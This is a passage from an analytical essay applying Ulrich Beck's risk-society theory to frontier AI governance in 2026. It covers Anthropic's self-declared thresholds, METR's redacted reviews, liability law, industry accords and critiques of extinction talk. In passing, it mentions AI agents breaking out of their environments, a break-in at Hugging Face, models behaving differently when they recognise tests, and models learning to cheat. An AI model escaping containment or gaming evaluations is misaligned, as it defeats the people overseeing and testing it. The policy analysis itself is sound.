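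The company also judges its own progress. In February it set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it built an automated system, compared the results and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. It removed the goal from its list on 19 October. The claim may well be right, but the company assessed the result against a target it had set itself.

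A more important threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets it if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if a year brings twice as much progress as it would have at the earlier pace and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change. On 10 November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure.

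Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of research. But Zinner found no separate announcement, so the public had to learn of it from an amendment to a stock-market document. Anthropic was still working out what meeting the threshold meant. It was also considering changes to the policy to keep people in control of how it develops models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

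Beck would have recognised an arrangement in which one company sets a threshold, decides when it has crossed it and then decides what follows. But the comparison with the agriculture ministry partly favours Anthropic, which declared its threshold met based on a forecast, whereas British officials waited for ten human cases before changing their minds about beef. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi credits the company with publishing alarming information in August that it could have withheld.

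Governments' own categories also involve choices about whom to protect. Fry points out that anyone who regulates by risk has to decide who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, and argues that the answers tend to repeat existing ideas about whose interests matter most. The AI Act, for example, bans most systems that infer emotions at work and at school, but classes them as high-risk at the border, where companies that meet certain requirements may sell them. The Act therefore gives office workers more protection from this technology than it gives asylum seekers.

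### Who may see the evidence

Over eleven weeks ending in late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave it internal test scores, data on unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

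Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The investigators disclose that the company removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore have little means of checking METR's verdict.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this criticism and defended the decision. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing a way to speed up a dangerous process can increase the danger, but it also coincides with the company's commercial interest. Almost nothing important had to be removed from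 an earlier assessment of four companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), perhaps because its subject was further from trade secrets.

Bank supervision suggests a way round the problem, because supervisors can read a bank's confidential accounts without publishing them and can order the bank to change. The European Commission now has similar powers over AI developers, and can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. But the AI Act's duties mostly apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and the models that were speeding up Anthropic's research were unreleased. California does cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, but the state receives only the company's own summary.

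METR takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations, but the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The access matters more, since a reviewer who annoys a company may not be invited back. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in admitted that a related worry had affected their drafting. In September Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it is too early to say what they will be able to publish.

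Legislators could require outside checks instead of leaving AI companies to invite them. An Illinois measure, SB 315, provides for audits. It matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditor. In 2001, investors in the energy company Enron learned that auditors the company paid had approved accounts that concealed enormous debts.

### What counts as proof

Developers publish a "system card" with each important model, describing how they tested it and what they concluded. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports. In its original review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR notes in its *Updated Review* (2026) that the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR could publish its disagreement but could not compel any action in response.

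By August, the disagreement between METR and Anthropic had shifted from the danger towards the wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, called that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

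If Anthropic's models normally gained 10 points a year on some scale, 20 points in a year would count as doubling and 19.7 would not. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could also have taken it to mean 13 points. A threshold can make whatever falls below it look harmless, as Beck said of pesticide limits. The uncertainty was also larger than the gap to the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed in July, but Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the October evidence showed that it had been.

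It is harder to show that a model is safe than that it is capable. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent breaks out of its test environment less than once in 100,000 runs, a developer needs about 300,000 runs without a breakout, because the number of clean runs required is roughly three divided by the rate. This holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test. Tests of ability also have limits, and Anthropic's best ones for automated research no longer distinguish between its strongest models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The same post mentions that a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed.

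Some researchers want developers to write a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea comes from older industries. After an explosion killed 167 people on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha in 1988, Britain required the operator of each platform to submit a safety case to a regulator for acceptance. The method can fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing fourteen people, although engineers had recently completed its safety case. An inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. The value of a safety case probably depends on who is entitled to reject it.

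### Who pays

Insurers offer frontier developers little cover, so compensation depends mainly on what victims can prove in court. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a careless AI developer had caused the damage. This would have eased the burden of proof that defeated the residents of Altenstadt, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

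A broader product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, keeps some of the idea. It covers software, lets judges order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and allows them to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it, and neither could someone who lost a job to a machine that had no defect.

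### Asking to be slowed down

The pace of AI development is a clear case of sub-politics, since a few companies set it. In July 2026 a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" raised the issue of pace, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

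Unlike in the Brent Spar dispute, the companies themselves were asking for restraint, and the government was against it. Beck hardly considered this possibility.

There is little sign that the call changed the pace at Anthropic. METR lists three unreleased models that the company finished training between July and October, the last of them in September or October, around the time of Amodei's essay or after it. Anthropic did promise to give the embedded evaluators access. OpenAI suspended some of its training that summer, but it did so after its own agents had broken out, and it decided for itself when the suspension would end. Accidents thus seem to have influenced decisions more than appeals did.

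An AI developer could sincerely want a general pause and still refuse to begin one. Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster. If one pauses, the chance falls from 5 per cent to 4, and that developer loses its customers to the other four. If all five pause, the chance falls to zero and none loses customers to the others. The Montreal Protocol solved a similar problem with trade restrictions, but no company can impose such a penalty on its rivals. Competition law could also prevent a joint pause, since it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce.

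Beck also wanted to protect employees' right to object. SB 53 goes further than the European whistleblower rules that would not have protected a Shell engineer with doubts. It protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But it covers only employees who work on such risks, and it protects reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, not to newspapers.

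### The Accord and the hotline

On 29 September the White House announced an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president praised it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

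CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its controls, including controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. These steps are useful, and the one on unexpected access clearly responds to the summer's break-ins. But the company hires the auditor and appoints the board, so the accord hardly changes who defines the risk.

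A few days before the accord, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing uses "AI". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings and warned against "illusions" about the differences between the countries.

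So far, the agreement amounts only to what Beck called enforced communication. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. A day later, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the improved mood between the two countries.

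A hotline can precede a larger agreement. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than two months later. Each could check the other's compliance from a distance because such explosions scatter radioactive dust. Air measurements can also expose banned CFCs. Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not what its computers are training, so a limit on AI development would require far more trust or far more intrusive inspection. Beck's theory is better at predicting that rival governments will talk about AI than that they will sign a treaty limiting it.

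### Does talk of extinction hide other harms?

Some scholars think the fear behind these agreements is itself the problem. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 search results. They found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and a habit of describing AI as if it were a human rival. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with today's real ones, and want attention to shift to how companies and governments use AI now. The critics they cite are concerned about the policing of vulnerable groups and society's dependence on privately owned systems.

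Another form of the complaint is that AI companies benefit commercially from warning about the danger. A company that warns that its product might end humanity is also advertising how powerful it is. If regulators respond by requiring a licence, established firms can afford one more easily than newcomers. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate that the most capable models be licensed. Beck's theory makes the suspicion more precise, because if only frontier laboratories can measure a danger, everyone else depends on them.

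The review is limited as evidence because it covers only papers indexed by September 2024 and leaves out books, preprints and reports, where supporters have made much of their case, including Carlsmith's six-step argument. Bareis and colleagues also name the investor Marc Andreessen among those whose ties to the vice-president helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is puzzling because Andreessen published an essay in 2023 ridiculing such fears.

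In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed about 10,800 Americans and Britons different headlines about AI. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned people more in any case. This counters the claim that fear of catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about parliaments, where time is short, although the AI Act shows that one law can both ban social scoring and regulate the largest models.

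Some of the record supports the charge that talk of extinction serves AI firms. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks that one of the leading campaign groups had helped to draft, and the governor vetoed it. The campaigners most afraid of extinction are often the companies' harshest critics. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in 2023, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself. A firm can still profit from a warning it did not invent, so it is probably more useful to ask which rules the firm then supports.

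### Beck and Giddens on the digital world

Beck turned to digital technology after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much data American intelligence services could collect. In an essay on the "digital freedom risk", he argued that this danger differs from a reactor accident because the disaster, complete surveillance, could happen without anyone noticing. People learned of the danger, he noted, only because one employee disclosed it. He wanted states to recognise the protection of personal data as a global human right.

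Beck's point about invisibility applies well to a slow loss of human influence but badly to the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim noticed and stopped.

Giddens served on the House of Lords committee that reported on AI in 2018, and he then called for a "Magna Carta" for the digital age. His principles were that AI should serve the common good, be intelligible and fair, respect privacy, come with changes to education, and never have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. Hardly anyone would object to principles this broad, which is also their weakness, since the charter does not specify who decides whether a model is deceiving people, or by what test.

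Later scholars have mostly used Beck to widen the subject. In *Risk Society and AI*, Følstad and Brandtzaeg argue that regulators examine one system at a time, while the danger may lie in the combined effect of all the systems a society adopts. Beck made a similar complaint about pesticides. Følstad and Brandtzaeg propose an open research commons where scientists and citizens share questions, data and results, partly to earn public trust. They also think AI resembles Beck's hazards because nobody is clearly responsible, which is true of many uses but not of July's break-in. They mistakenly write that Beck did not address digital technology. Liao's doctoral thesis from Taiwan, *風險社會理論下新興科技風險治理框架之建構研究* (2025), builds a framework with three levels: general elements such as participation and legitimacy, adaptation to particular technologies, and global, anticipatory rules for cases such as AI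 agents.

### What the theory would change

Beck's remedies for chemical pollution apply fairly directly to AI. The developer should bear the burden of proof, and someone else should decide whether the proof is good enough. Developers already write the argument for safety, but neither California nor the European Union requires them to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. A regulator that could refuse approval would also have to state what evidence would satisfy it. Otherwise it could demand proof that no evidence can provide, as the United States did with Iraq.

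Beck also wanted experts who do not depend on the industry. METR comes close, but a public body with its own budget and a legal right of access would not have to rely on being invited back. Timing matters as much as independence. In the Brent Spar dispute, both sides accepted an inventory that cost only £200,000, but it arrived after the decision. Expertise should also extend beyond machine learning. Hugging Face's engineers stopped the July attack and knew things about it that its makers did not, just as the Cumbrian farmers knew things about sheep that the scientists did not.

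The people affected are harder to include. Neighbours of a chemical works can attend a licence hearing, but a frontier model could affect people anywhere, so there is no obvious local group to invite. A randomly chosen assembly of citizens could advise on which dangers are tolerable, though its members would rely on experts for the facts. Residents near a planned data centre can often object to its noise and its use of water and electricity, but usually not to what its computers will be used to train.

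Slower development of frontier AI would give researchers time to find faults, but it might also let a less careful competitor catch up, and Beck's theory offers no guidance on how to weigh the two. His remedies can determine who checks the work, but they don't help with how to do it, including the technical problem of training a model that does not learn to cheat.

Hearings and second opinions also take time. If developers now make two years' progress in one, the technology changes twice as much during a year-long procedure as it would have before. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.
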